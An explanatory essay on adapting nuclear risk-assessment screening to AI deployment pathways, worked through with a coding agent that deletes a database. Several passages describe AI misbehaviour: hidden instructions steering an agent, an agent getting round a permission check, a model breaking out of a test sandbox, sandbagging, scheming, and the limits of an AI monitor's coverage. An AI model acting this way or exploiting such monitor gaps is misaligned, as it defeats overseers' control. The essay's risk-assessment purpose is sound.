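# How to decide which AI deployment pathways need a detailed hazard assessment

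## What screening is for and the terms it uses

Screening is a way of deciding which risks to study closely when there is no time to study all of them. An analyst lists the ways something could go badly wrong, then uses criteria chosen in advance to decide which ones get a detailed assessment. Nuclear engineers have done this since at least the 1980s, mainly for external hazards such as floods, tornadoes and aircraft crashes, because nobody can model every event that might upset a reactor. Companies and regulators that assess AI systems have the same problem, because a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to study each one carefully.

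The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a survey of practice in six countries by an arm of the OECD, reproduces two official definitions of screening. The American one describes a process that includes or excludes items by defined criteria. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition gives the purpose, which is to eliminate the less significant factors so that analysts can concentrate on the more significant ones. A usable screening needs a purpose to justify its criteria, and it needs criteria so that the results don't depend entirely on who does the screening.

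Analysts also screen out hazards without meaning to. The Nuclear Energy Agency points out that nuclear risk assessments leave out armed conflict and pandemics, although such events have historically recurred every few decades to every few centuries. Some omissions like these were probably unintentional. A written screening at least lets critics see what the analysts left out and why.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that any model of the risks from the most advanced AI systems has to focus on a narrow subset of scenarios. It found no objective criteria for when such a subset is large enough. No published AI framework appears to choose its scenarios by their share of the total risk, as some nuclear guidance does. Applying the nuclear method to AI is therefore an extrapolation and should not be described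 as existing AI practice.

### The terms, with a coding agent as the example

A software company might give a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision) a login to its servers. The harm the company would worry about most is the permanent loss of customer records.

A *hazard* is anything with the potential to cause harm. Here it is the agent's ability to change and delete files on live servers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* applies the word to the bad outcome itself, while Jackson and colleagues apply it to the model's latent capabilities, at the start of the chain of events that leads to harm. Their usage suits AI better because a capability does no damage until someone or something uses it.

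A *deployment pathway* is a causal route from one use or release of an AI system, through stated steps, to a stated harm. In one pathway at the company, an engineer asks the agent to clear out old test data, the agent runs the delete command against the live database, the permissions allow it, and the backup turns out to be unusable. In another, an outsider hides instructions in a document that the agent reads, and the agent follows them and wipes the same database. The hazard and the harm are the same in both cases, but they count as two pathways because different safeguards would stop them.

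The *contribution* of a pathway is the risk it adds. Suppose the agent would run the mistaken command twice a year, the permissions fail to block it one time in ten, and the backup fails one time in twenty. The contribution is then 2 × 1/10 × 1/20, or 0.01 losses per year. (All the figures for this company are invented.) This is a frequency, which *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) defines as the average number of occurrences per unit of time. It does not mean that losses will occur at regular hundred-year intervals, and for very rare events the paper calls the corresponding interval a theoretical concept. The frequency is useful because analysts can combine it with other frequencies and probabilities.

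Where harms differ in size, an analyst can multiply frequency by size to get a pathway's expected harm per year. If losing the records costs $5 million, the pathway contributes $50,000 a year. A $500 nuisance that happened a hundred times a year would contribute the same amount, but most managers would not treat the two alike. Siu and colleagues likewise object that expressing risk as the product of frequency and size hides the difference between frequent small accidents and rare enormous ones.

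*Total risk* is the sum of the contributions of all pathways in scope. Suppose it is 0.04 losses per year, of which the mistaken deletion contributes 0.01. *Baseline risk* is the risk of the same harm without the deployment. Human engineers also delete databases, and suppose the company's history suggests 0.2 losses per year before the agent arrived. The *reference risk* is whichever quantity an analyst divides a contribution by to get its share. The mistaken deletion is 25% of the total risk but only 5% of the baseline risk, so a rule that drops everything below 10% would discard the pathway only if the baseline is the reference. Anyone who quotes a share therefore has to name the reference risk. In AI, the baseline is often uncertain.

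### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

In the nuclear industry, a retained pathway is usually studied in detail as part of a probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. A PRA assesses what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. F. R. Farmer proposed the general framework in 1967, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first comprehensive application to nuclear plants. According to Siu and colleagues, one of the study's surprising findings was that a small pipe break could contribute more to the overall risk than the large break that plants had to be designed to withstand.

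Analysts first choose the outcome to prevent, which for a reactor is usually severe damage to the core. They then list the *initiating events* that could lead to it, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate the yearly frequency of each.

An *event tree* starts from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Each route through the branches is one accident sequence. In the company's case, the initiating event is the mistaken delete command, the first branch is the permission check and the second is the backup. A *fault tree* starts from the failure of one safeguard and traces it back, through AND and OR gates, to the component failures and human errors that could cause it. The backup might fail because the nightly job had silently stopped (3%) or because the agent's login also reaches the backup store, so the same command deletes the backup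 too (2%). Either is enough, so an OR gate joins them, and their combined probability is roughly the one in twenty used above.

AND gates need more care because their inputs may not be independent. If two backups each fail one time in twenty, and fail independently, both will fail one time in four hundred. That figure doesn't hold if a single login can erase both. Nuclear analysts pay particular attention to causes that disable several components together. Jackson and colleagues observe that AI risk models, however, tend to assume independence between parameters, although an AI model's capabilities are likely to rise together across the steps of a scenario.

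Last comes the addition. The likelihood of an outcome, as a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts it, is the sum of the sequence frequencies:

total frequency = Σᵢ fᵢ × Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of initiating event i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that, once the event has happened, sequence j follows and ends in the outcome. For a reactor, the result is the *core damage frequency*. Each term is a contribution, and the contributions add up to the total risk, so we can speak of a pathway's share of that total. The total is too high if one accident is counted twice. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives the example of a loss of outside power that cuts off the normal water supply to the reactor. An analyst who lists both as initiating events has to count the associated risk only once. The same double counting could happen when hidden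 instructions cause a mistaken deletion.

Analysts also have to decide how far along the chain to count. A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage, Level 2 goes on to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 reaches health effects and economic losses. The uncertainty grows at each level. The company could likewise stop at "records lost" or continue to the harm its customers suffer, but it cannot compare two pathways if their analyses stop at different points.

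Detailed assessment takes a lot of staff, time and money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that even the most basic probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) model takes a lot of effort, and the NRC had to limit its own attempt at a very complete one. Staff planning a Level 3 PRA of a whole reactor site described a fixed headcount, a fixed budget and four years to finish, and told a meeting at the agency that they would do some parts only partially and others not at all. According to the project's documents, shortages of time, resources and plant information led to simplifications. An AI developer with a release date will certainly have to leave things out too, since a regulator with decades of practice had to.

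AI poses a further problem that more money does not solve. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can specify most failure modes in advance, and Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is a poor fit for language models in open-ended settings. In the coding example, a fault tree handles permissions and backups well because they are ordinary engineering. The "twice a year" estimate at the start of the calculation is much less certain, and the next version of the model may change it suddenly.

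### Three kinds of screening

The Nuclear Energy Agency sorts existing practice into deterministic screening, absolute frequency screening and screening relative to a particular plant.

Deterministic screening excludes a hazard on the basis of a regulation, a standard or judgment, without estimating its risk. Typically, the reason is that the hazard cannot affect the site, as with tsunamis and a plant far enough inland. Similarly, a company whose agent never reads text from outside could exclude the hidden-instructions pathway, provided that such text really cannot reach the agent.

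With absolute frequency screening, analysts pick a cutoff and exclude any event that happens less often. The agency's example is the impact of a meteorite more than five kilometres across. If the yearly probability of such an impact is 5 in 100 million, analysts may choose to ignore anything rarer. Everyone can apply the same cutoff, but an event's frequency doesn't show how harmful it would be, so the cutoff has to be low enough for the worst harm on the list.

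Relative screening, in the agency's sense, depends on the design of the plant. The analyst assumes the initiating event has happened, calculates the probability that core damage follows, and compares this *conditional core damage probability* with a preset value. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission filters out minor inspection issues this way. For the coding agent, the equivalent is the probability of permanent loss once the wrong command has run. That might be one in a thousand at a company with offline backups and one in two at a company where the agent's login can access everything, so the same event would be screened out at the first company but not at the second.

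Unlike the measures above, a *relative threshold* compares a pathway's risk with the total. It is a share of the reference risk, for instance 1%, and some of the guidance in the agency's survey includes such a rule. The conditional probability measures how fragile a set-up is once trouble has begun, whereas a share measures how much a pathway adds to the rest of the risk, including how often the trouble begins. The share is more useful for dividing up an analyst's time.

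### Screening threshold and acceptance threshold

A *screening threshold* determines how much study a pathway gets, and an *acceptance threshold* determines whether the deployment may go ahead. They are easy to confuse because both tend to be small numbers per year.

The American safety goals for nuclear plants concern acceptance, or how safe is safe enough. One goal limits people's risk of prompt death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of the risk they already face from other accidents. But Siu and colleagues stress that regulators weigh numerical results together with safety margins, layered defences and compliance with existing rules.

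Screening rules are different. A Canadian standard requires that dropping a contributor "shall not affect the assessment of risk". The US Department of Energy allows analysts to leave out an event only if including it would not change the characterisation of the sequences that matter. Both rules protect the accuracy of the assessment, and neither addresses whether anyone should tolerate the risk.

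Screening determines which pathways need a detailed assessment, not which are safe. A pathway below the screening threshold still carries risk. An easy fix for it is still worth making, and the combined risk of many such pathways could exceed what the company would accept. A pathway above the threshold may still prove acceptable. For example, the company may study the mistaken deletion for a month and then deploy the agent as planned.

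Most existing AI thresholds concern acceptance rather than screening. Developers' safety frameworks define capability levels that trigger mitigations or a pause in deployment. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets how severe a harm must be to fall in scope, but it doesn't specify a frequency. A developer could follow its framework and comply with SB 53 but still have no rule for deciding which pathways to study.

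### The two errors

Screening can drop a pathway that matters, or it can send a trivial one for detailed study.

Early nuclear PRAs had important omissions. They concentrated on reactors at full power. A French study then found that core damage during shutdown and low-power operation could, under some conditions, be about as frequent as at full power, and Siu and colleagues recount how American analysts had to extend their models. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists called the results of plant risk calculations overly optimistic and objected that they considered only damage to the core, although used fuel in storage pools is also a serious health hazard. The objection had substance, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later listed shutdown, spent fuel storage and accidents at several reactors at once among the things its Level 3 project would add.

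Analysts who study a pathway unnecessarily lose time, but they discover the mistake when the detailed result comes out small. If they wrongly drop a pathway, nobody studies it or builds a safeguard for it, and the estimate of total risk is too low. They may not notice the mistake until an accident happens.

As a rough calculation, a detailed study is worth its cost when p × L exceeds C, where p is the chance that the pathway is serious, L is the loss if a serious pathway goes unstudied, and C is the cost of the study. If the study costs $20,000 and the loss would be $2 million, the study is worth doing at any p above 1%. This assumes that the study would find the problem and that the company would then fix it. Nuclear thresholds do not come with this kind of derivation, and often come with none. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that many guidance documents give a number without the reason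 for it.

If a team of fixed size keeps every pathway and spends its months on trivial ones, it has no time left for the serious ones, which then go unassessed just as if they had been wrongly screened out. An advisory committee to the American regulator warned in 1991 that if conservative assumptions enter both the assessment and the decision, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered". Analysts usually compromise by working in passes. They first apply deliberately pessimistic assumptions to every scenario, then work on more realistic assumptions only for the scenarios that still look important.

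### The order of the steps

*Methods for External Event Screening Quantification* (Ravindra and Banon, 1992) divides the analysis of external events at nuclear plants into three stages: identification and initial screening, bounding analysis, and detailed analysis. Its review of published probabilistic risk assessments found that external events other than earthquakes, floods, fires and extreme winds had contributed a negligible amount to plant risk, which suggests why this staged approach saves so much labour. It is not known whether the risk from AI deployments is also concentrated in a few pathways. The stages can be adapted to an AI deployment as follows.

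1. List the deployment pathways, as completely as possible.
2. Drop those that cannot matter, without estimating their risk.
3. Set a screening threshold for the rest, along with a limit on the *discarded risk*, which is the sum of the contributions of all the pathways that analysts screen out.
4. Make a *bounding estimate* of each remaining contribution, meaning a rough figure that the true value very probably does not exceed, and compare it with the threshold.
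5. If the reference risk is itself uncertain, check whether the decision survives a different value.
6. Study the retained pathways in detail, and repeat the screening when the system, its use or the evidence changes.

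## Listing the deployment pathways

Analysts can only screen hazards they have listed, so nuclear analysts start from an existing list. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, provides a catalogue of about 68 external hazards, and the analysts at each site add their own. With the catalogue, they don't have to rely on memory, and they must openly cross off any hazard they leave out.

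AI developers don't appear to have an agreed catalogue of deployment pathways. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, looked at how the leading companies' safety frameworks describe the search for hazards. The frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but none describes a systematic method. Two published methods could provide one. The first goes through the properties of the AI system, and the second through the commands that people and machines give each other.

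### Going through the properties of the system

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept that nobody can list every way an AI system could cause harm. They propose sampling the possibilities in an orderly way, using a taxonomy of "aspects" in four categories:

- *Capabilities* are what the system can do, such as planning.
- *Domain knowledge* is expertise that could be dangerous, such as knowledge of software vulnerabilities.
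- *Affordances* are the tools, permissions and surroundings that let the system act.
- *Impact domains* are where the harm ends up, whether with individuals, society or the biosphere.

Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, then individual hazards. The published taxonomy has ten groups and about sixty aspects. The two lowest levels hold only examples, so assessors must add the hazards of their own system, and they can borrow from older catalogues. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of computer attackers' techniques, includes phishing, which assessors can adapt into the hazard of a model writing fraudulent emails tailored to each victim.

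Assessors take one aspect at a time, hold everything else about the system fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible if that aspect reaches its highest plausible level. For tool access, they might imagine that the coding agent can use everything its login reaches. The mistaken deletion of the live database is then possible, even though the agent is no more capable than before. Assessors must also consider harm from both incompetence, such as the mistaken deletion, and competence, such as the agent finding a way round the permission check to finish its task.

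The assessors then write each pathway as a causal chain. They can work forwards from an aspect, as in an event tree, or backwards from a harm, as in a fault tree. The project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, suggests some initiating events, such as a hostile user who bypasses the model's safeguards, fine-tuning that changes its behaviour, or a sudden jump in capabilities. Working backwards tends to reveal different factors, such as the agent's access to the backup store.

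An organisation chooses the level of detail before it begins. A shallow assessment covers only the ten groups. A deeper one goes through individual aspects, and can also cover interacting pairs of aspects and the ways harm spreads through society. The work grows quickly, since ten groups make 45 pairs but sixty aspects make nearly 1,800 pairs and more than 34,000 triples. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore advise assessors to look for triples among known and imagined threats instead of going through them all.

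For each scenario, assessors pick one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, which run from odds of one in ten or better down to less than one in a trillion. A table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the final report card shows the highest level in each group. This shows the worst problem but isn't enough for screening by share, because a group with one scenario at level 5 looks the same as a group with thirty. The likelihoods also refer to whatever period the assessors chose, so analysts would have to convert them to yearly frequencies before adding them.

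Another drawback of using the method to list pathways is that assessors decide which ones to pursue from a first impression of severity while they generate scenarios, so they screen pathways before anyone has stated a criterion. A company that wants a full list should also write down the pathways it passes over. There is also little evidence yet on how many pathways assessors find with the method. Wisakanto and colleagues report favourable comments from expert reviewers, but the tool is an early spreadsheet version and they leave studies of its coverage to future work.

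### Going through the chain of command

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is based on the idea that harm happens when control over a system is inadequate, which is possible even if every component works as designed. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and the car industry. The company with the coding agent could follow its four stages like this.

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. An example is "the agent can write to the live database while no usable backup exists".
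2. Draw the control structure, which shows everyone and everything that gives commands, what they command, and what feedback they get. The drawing would include the engineers, their managers, the agent, the permission system and the backup job.
3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur.

The third stage is central to the method because in it the analyst asks the same four questions about every command, such as "the engineer suspends the agent's login".

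- *Not given:* the agent runs a wrong command and nobody suspends it.
- *Given, and harmful:* the engineer suspends the agent while it is moving records, and half of them disappear.
- *Given at the wrong time:* the engineer acts after the agent has reached the backup.
- *Given for the wrong duration:* the engineer restores the login before anyone has found the cause.

In the fourth stage, the analyst looks for reasons. The alert might go to a channel nobody watches at night, or the engineer on duty might have no authority to stop a job that a manager wants finished. An analyst who looked only for broken components would easily miss the second reason.

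Mylius tried STPA on an imagined AI company whose own research agent might be untrustworthy. Mylius identified 18 hazards, analysed one of them in detail, and found technical, human and organisational causes that were not explicit in an existing safety argument for the same scenario. The comparison is weak because that argument was only a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The evidence on the effort required is better but comes from outside AI safety. Two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of Google's services and found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents.

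STPA identifies causes but not their frequencies, so it can produce a list of pathways but cannot screen them. It also covers only what is in the drawing, so if the company forgets that a contractor holds a copy of the agent's login, the four questions will miss the contractor. Mylius suggests using STPA to check the coverage of existing work, which seems the most sensible use for it here. The company could build its list from the taxonomy and then use STPA to look for missing pathways.

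### Deciding what counts as one pathway

Both methods let analysts make entries as broad or as narrow as they like, and this choice can determine the outcome of the screening. The mistaken deletion contributes 0.01 losses per year, which is 25% of the company's total risk of 0.04. If an analyst splits it into ten entries, one for each team that uses the agent, each entry contributes 0.001 losses per year, or 2.5% of the total. A rule that drops everything below 10% would keep the single entry but discard all ten smaller ones, although their combined risk is the same. An absolute threshold of 0.005 losses per year would have the same result.

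Combining pathways into one broad entry has the opposite effect. An entry called "the agent damages data" would pass any test, but analysts would not know from it where to look.

The company should therefore set its grouping rules before it estimates anything. Otherwise, an analyst who knows the threshold and wants to avoid the study can keep splitting pathways until each one falls below it. A workable rule is to treat two causal chains as one pathway if they end in the same harm and the same safeguards would stop them. The ten teams rely on the same permission check and the same backup, so their deletions count as one pathway. Analysts can also add up similar pathways and test the total against the threshold before dropping any of them. The limit on discarded risk provides a further check.

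The level of detail in a taxonomy also affects how finely risk is divided. An assessment of sixty aspects cuts the same risk into smaller pieces than an assessment of ten groups, so if both use the same threshold, the more detailed assessment may discard more of the risk. The report card in the method of Wisakanto and colleagues has a similar weakness, because splitting one scenario into ten can push each piece into a lower likelihood band and so reduce the highest level on the card.

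Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap so that a hazard missed under one heading may turn up under another. This helps analysts find pathways, but it can also lead to double counting, so analysts have to merge duplicate entries before calculating a total.

### Hazards that occur together

Some pathways require two failures at once. The coding agent gets a mistaken delete command past the permission check 0.2 times a year, and the nightly backup job is out of action 3% of the time. If these failures are independent, they coincide 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 times a year. But engineers might pause the backup job during maintenance, which is also when they ask the agent to clear out old data. Studying the agent and the backup separately would miss this connection. If half of the mistaken commands occur while the backup is paused for maintenance, the two failures coincide 0.2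 × 0.5 = 0.1 times a year, about seventeen times as often.

The list has to include combinations before assessors start dropping items, because a hazard that looks harmless alone may still matter as half of a pair. For each pair of aspects, Wisakanto and colleagues ask whether it opens a new pathway, worsens an existing one or changes its character. They also give an example in which advanced reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system together allow an attack that no two of them would.

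Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. If an update makes an agent misread a common instruction, its copies may delete records at hundreds of customers in the same week. An analyst who treats each customer separately can still get the average number of losses right, but will miss the possibility that they all happen at once. Simultaneous loss is a different and larger harm, so it should have its own entry. Methods for estimating such losses are poor, and Wisakanto and colleagues name correlated failures across AI systems as one of the most important gaps for future research.

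### What reviewers found when they made their own list

Google DeepMind has published a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developer doesn't share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the safety case for about a day a week over three months. The reviewers drew up their own pathways and compared them with DeepMind's.

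DeepMind described three threats: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. Its argument rested on the theory that a model would need both the stealth of the best humans and at least basic *situational awareness* (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. The reviewers found the description useful but informal. DeepMind did not argue that the list was complete or indicate that it had used a recognised method to find the threats.

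The reviewers' own pathways fell into two classes. In *precursor pathways*, a model weakens the company's safety systems, and a later model causes harm because of that weakness. In *harm-materialisation pathways*, a model causes the harm directly. Some pathways require no scheming. In one precursor pathway, staff hand over more and more work to AI, which could be well-intentioned, until they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice when something is wrong. The reviewers thought this pathway highly plausible wherever oversight was weak, but rated the plausibility of deliberate undermining as low to moderate. These ratings are judgments rather than frequencies, so they don't show how much either pathway would contribute to the total risk.

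Analysts can leave pathways off the list because of a theory about what harm requires. An analyst who only looked for pathways that involve stealth, for example, would never have listed over-reliance. Barrett and colleagues also offer two historical cases against the theory that harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code. Neither case involved stealth. The CrowdStrike case is stronger evidence, because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm.

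The reviewers found gaps between categories as well. DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment, but not misuse and misalignment in combination. The evaluations also tested the model mostly by itself, whereas a deployed system has memory, tools and instructions that may supply some of the awareness the model lacks. A list should therefore describe the system as people will use it.

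In DeepMind's defence, some of the disagreement may be about scope. The headline claim covered severe harm in general, but the text mostly discussed scheming. The reviewers couldn't tell whether ordinary mistakes were meant to count. They also couldn't establish whether the company had used the document in a deployment decision or published it as research.

### When the list cannot be complete

One could object that listing pathways won't work, because an open-ended system has no complete list of them. The external hazards at a nuclear site change slowly, while an AI system gets new users, tools and versions every few months. A long, orderly list could then make people overconfident.

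The objection is right about completeness, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully deal with unknown risks. But the direction of the error is predictable. Missing pathways make the estimated total risk too low, which makes the listed pathways' shares of it too high. If the company's true total is 0.08 losses per year rather than the estimated 0.04, the mistaken deletion accounts for 12.5% of it rather than 25%. With a relative threshold, an incomplete list therefore leads analysts to study too many of the pathways they know about, while the missing ones still go unstudied.

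A partial remedy is to add a catch-all entry for everything else, with an estimate above zero. Suppose comparable deployments have run for a combined T years without a loss from an unlisted cause. If the underlying rate is constant, the usual 95% upper limit on it is about 3/T per year. After one year the limit is three losses per year, which is too high to be useful next to a total of 0.04. The company would need about 75 years of combined experience to bring the limit down to 0.04, and much of that experience would lose its value when a new model arrived. Nobody can study the entry in detail either, because it has no steps. The company can still use it to justify safeguards that work whatever the cause, such as an offline backup. This helps when every route to the harm passes through the same last barrier, which is not true of damage to public trust.

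Independent lists help catch pathways that one group would overlook but another would think of. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work alone before they talk to each other or read the developer's analysis. Their advice draws on their own project, where they went back at the end to the doubts each member had noted on first reading and found a few significant ones that the structured review had never developed.

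Two teams' lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many pathways both have missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 20 pathways, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. Both teams must use the same grouping rules, and the method assumes that they search independently and that all pathways are equally easy to find. Both teams have probably read the same papers and will think of the same famous scenarios, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. It helps to recruit people with different backgrounds, such as a database administrator. It also helps to have them write their lists before they see a taxonomy, because Wisakanto and colleagues warn that ready-made examples can narrow people's thinking.

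Incident data can reveal pathways that no team imagined and, unlike the other two remedies, give some idea of frequency. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend incident collections as a source of entries, and Mylius would use reported incidents to check the possible causes identified through STPA. Near misses are worth collecting too, since they usually outnumber accidents. But incident records only cover harms that have already happened, and the most severe harms from AI mostly have not.

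There is no agreed point at which to stop searching for pathways. Wisakanto and colleagues leave the decision to the assessors, who must record their reasons. A company could reasonably stop when a new independent list and a new batch of incidents both fit under its existing entries, and keep the catch-all entry for any pathways it has missed.

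## Dropping pathways without a risk estimate

Some pathways need no arithmetic, because an analyst can give a plain reason why they don't matter. Nuclear analysts have a short list of such reasons. The version in IAEA-TECDOC-1804, a 2016 technical document from the International Atomic Energy Agency, has five, and analysts may drop an external hazard if any one of them holds:

1. The hazard cannot start an accident at the plant.
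2. It develops slowly enough for staff to deal with it.
3. Another hazard on the list already includes it.
4. It is less severe than an event the plant's design already allows for.
5. It is rarer than another hazard on the list, and its consequences are no worse.

Other lists exist, and an OECD survey found that nuclear analysts use many different criteria to screen external hazards. AI developers don't appear to have adopted any of these lists.

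### The five criteria applied to an AI deployment

An AI pathway cannot start if the system has no access to the thing it would damage, or if it lacks the skill. The company's coding agent cannot delete the live database with a login that only permits reading. To confirm this, an engineer should log in as the agent, try the deletion, and then check which other passwords and keys the agent can reach. The check for other passwords and keys is easy to skip, but capable models do find routes that nobody intended. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment) alone. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If an agent is capable, someone should try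 to get around its access limits before anyone relies on them.

The second criterion covers hazards like coastal erosion, which gives a nuclear plant years of warning. For AI, it covers harm that builds up while people can still reverse it. Suppose the agent corrupts a few customer records a day and the company keeps its backups for 90 days. The pathway can be dropped under this criterion only if the company would notice and repair the problem less than 90 days after the first error. If the company relies on a quarterly audit to find the errors, finding them could take 92 days, and the backups made before the errors began would already be gone.

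The evidence for this criterion must cover every step from alarm to repair, not only the detection rate in a test. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an AI supervisor that monitors its staff's coding agents for misaligned actions. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks. But for most staff it checked as few as a tenth of code edits and commands, along with the steps before each one. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model. Slow harm can also make the people who are meant to notice it less able to do so, as in the pathway where staff hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand their own systems.

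The third criterion mostly removes duplicates. If the agent deletes the live database because it misreads a date, and the same permission check and backup would stop it, the case belongs under the existing entry for mistaken deletion. The analyst has to add its frequency to that entry. If misread dates cause one wrong command a year on top of the existing two, the combined contribution is 3 × 1/10 × 1/20, or 0.015 losses per year. Deleting the duplicate and leaving the original at 0.01 would understate the risk by a third.

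Under the fourth criterion, a nuclear analyst can ignore hail if the plant can withstand debris from a tornado, and a company can ignore the accidental deletion of one table if it can restore its whole database from an offline copy. The company should have completed a successful restoration recently, and it should know that the safeguard covers the pathway in question. Anthropic's bioweapon filters, for example, were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An analyst could easily have dropped misuse by contractors because the filters could stop more determined attackers, even though the filters were off in those exchanges.

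Anthropic has used an argument much like the fifth criterion. Its security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring the standard to protect against sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risk, gives the reasons. The harm Anthropic feared from biological and chemical misuse required many people to have an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to give them that access. Few employees could steal the weights, too.

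The comparison of frequencies is plausible, but the criterion also requires that the consequences be no worse. A developer can patch a jailbreak after discovering it but cannot recall stolen weights. Analysts using this criterion should therefore compare how long the harm lasts as well as how it begins.

### Claims that the model lacks the ability

Developers often argue that a model is not skilled enough to cause the harm. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was an *inability claim* of this kind. Such a claim covers only pathways that require a rare skill, such as designing a new pathogen. It doesn't cover the coding agent's most likely accident, because running a delete command takes no rare skill.

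The evidence that a model lacks an ability is usually a test it failed. Passing would prove the ability, but a model can fail for reasons other than inability. The test may have been harder than the real task, or it may have measured a skill an attacker doesn't need. The testers may have handled the model badly. The model may have failed by chance or on purpose. Anyone claiming inability has to address each of these possibilities.

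The case for dropping a pathway should first name the step that the model cannot perform and show that every version of the pathway depends on it. The model's weakness at that step offers little protection if an attacker could hire a person to do it. The test should be no harder than the step itself, because a model that fails an easier version probably can't do the real step.

Testers also need to get the model's best performance out of it, which researchers call *elicitation*. Anthropic measured how long a mathematics problem Claude Opus 4.6 could solve half the time without writing out its reasoning, where length means the time a person would need. The result was 2.4 minutes when the problem appeared once in the prompt and 3.3 minutes when it appeared five times. Repetition alone, which takes an attacker no effort, raised the measured ability by more than a third. Anthropic's record of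 policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) still includes its 2024 admission that some of its dangerous-capability tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step and taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but attackers have months to find better techniques, and testers typically have less time.

The number of attempts a user can make also matters. If a model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the usual 95% upper limit on its true success rate is 3/100, or 3%. If the true rate is 3%, someone who tries 100 times has a probability of 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, about 95%, of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. So although a hundred failures are good evidence that the model is unreliable, they are weak evidence that a user who keeps trying and can recognise a right answer will never get one.

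A test result also becomes outdated, because developers keep training models and users build better tools around them. Anthropic's early policy therefore required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The company replaced the margin in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to predict confidently how large it should be. Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, such as that of May 2025, allowed deployment under ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. That wording reflects the uncertainty better, but it leaves more to the judgment of people who want to release the model.

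The hardest problem is that a model that recognises a test could fail it deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or behave well only while testers are watching. Anthropic's current policy acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the model may recognise those too.

In February 2026, Anthropic used evidence about Claude Opus 4.5 to argue that its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was unlikely to be able to deceive all the tests. Opus 4.5 could not scheme subtly when testers tried to make it do so, and its behaviour in very wide use showed no major differences from its behaviour in testing. Opus 4.6 was only moderately different from Opus 4.5. The comparison between testing and use is the most valuable part of this argument because it doesn't depend on any single test. But it can only reveal behaviour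 that someone would notice, and Anthropic conceded that these observations alone could not rule out a model that consistently evades detection. The claim that Opus 4.5 cannot scheme subtly is also a claim of inability based on a test.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highly on a 2025 mathematics contest, also without written reasoning, and Anthropic attributed the score to leaked questions rather than hidden reasoning ability. An error like this leads to an unnecessary study, which is less serious than wrongly dropping a pathway.

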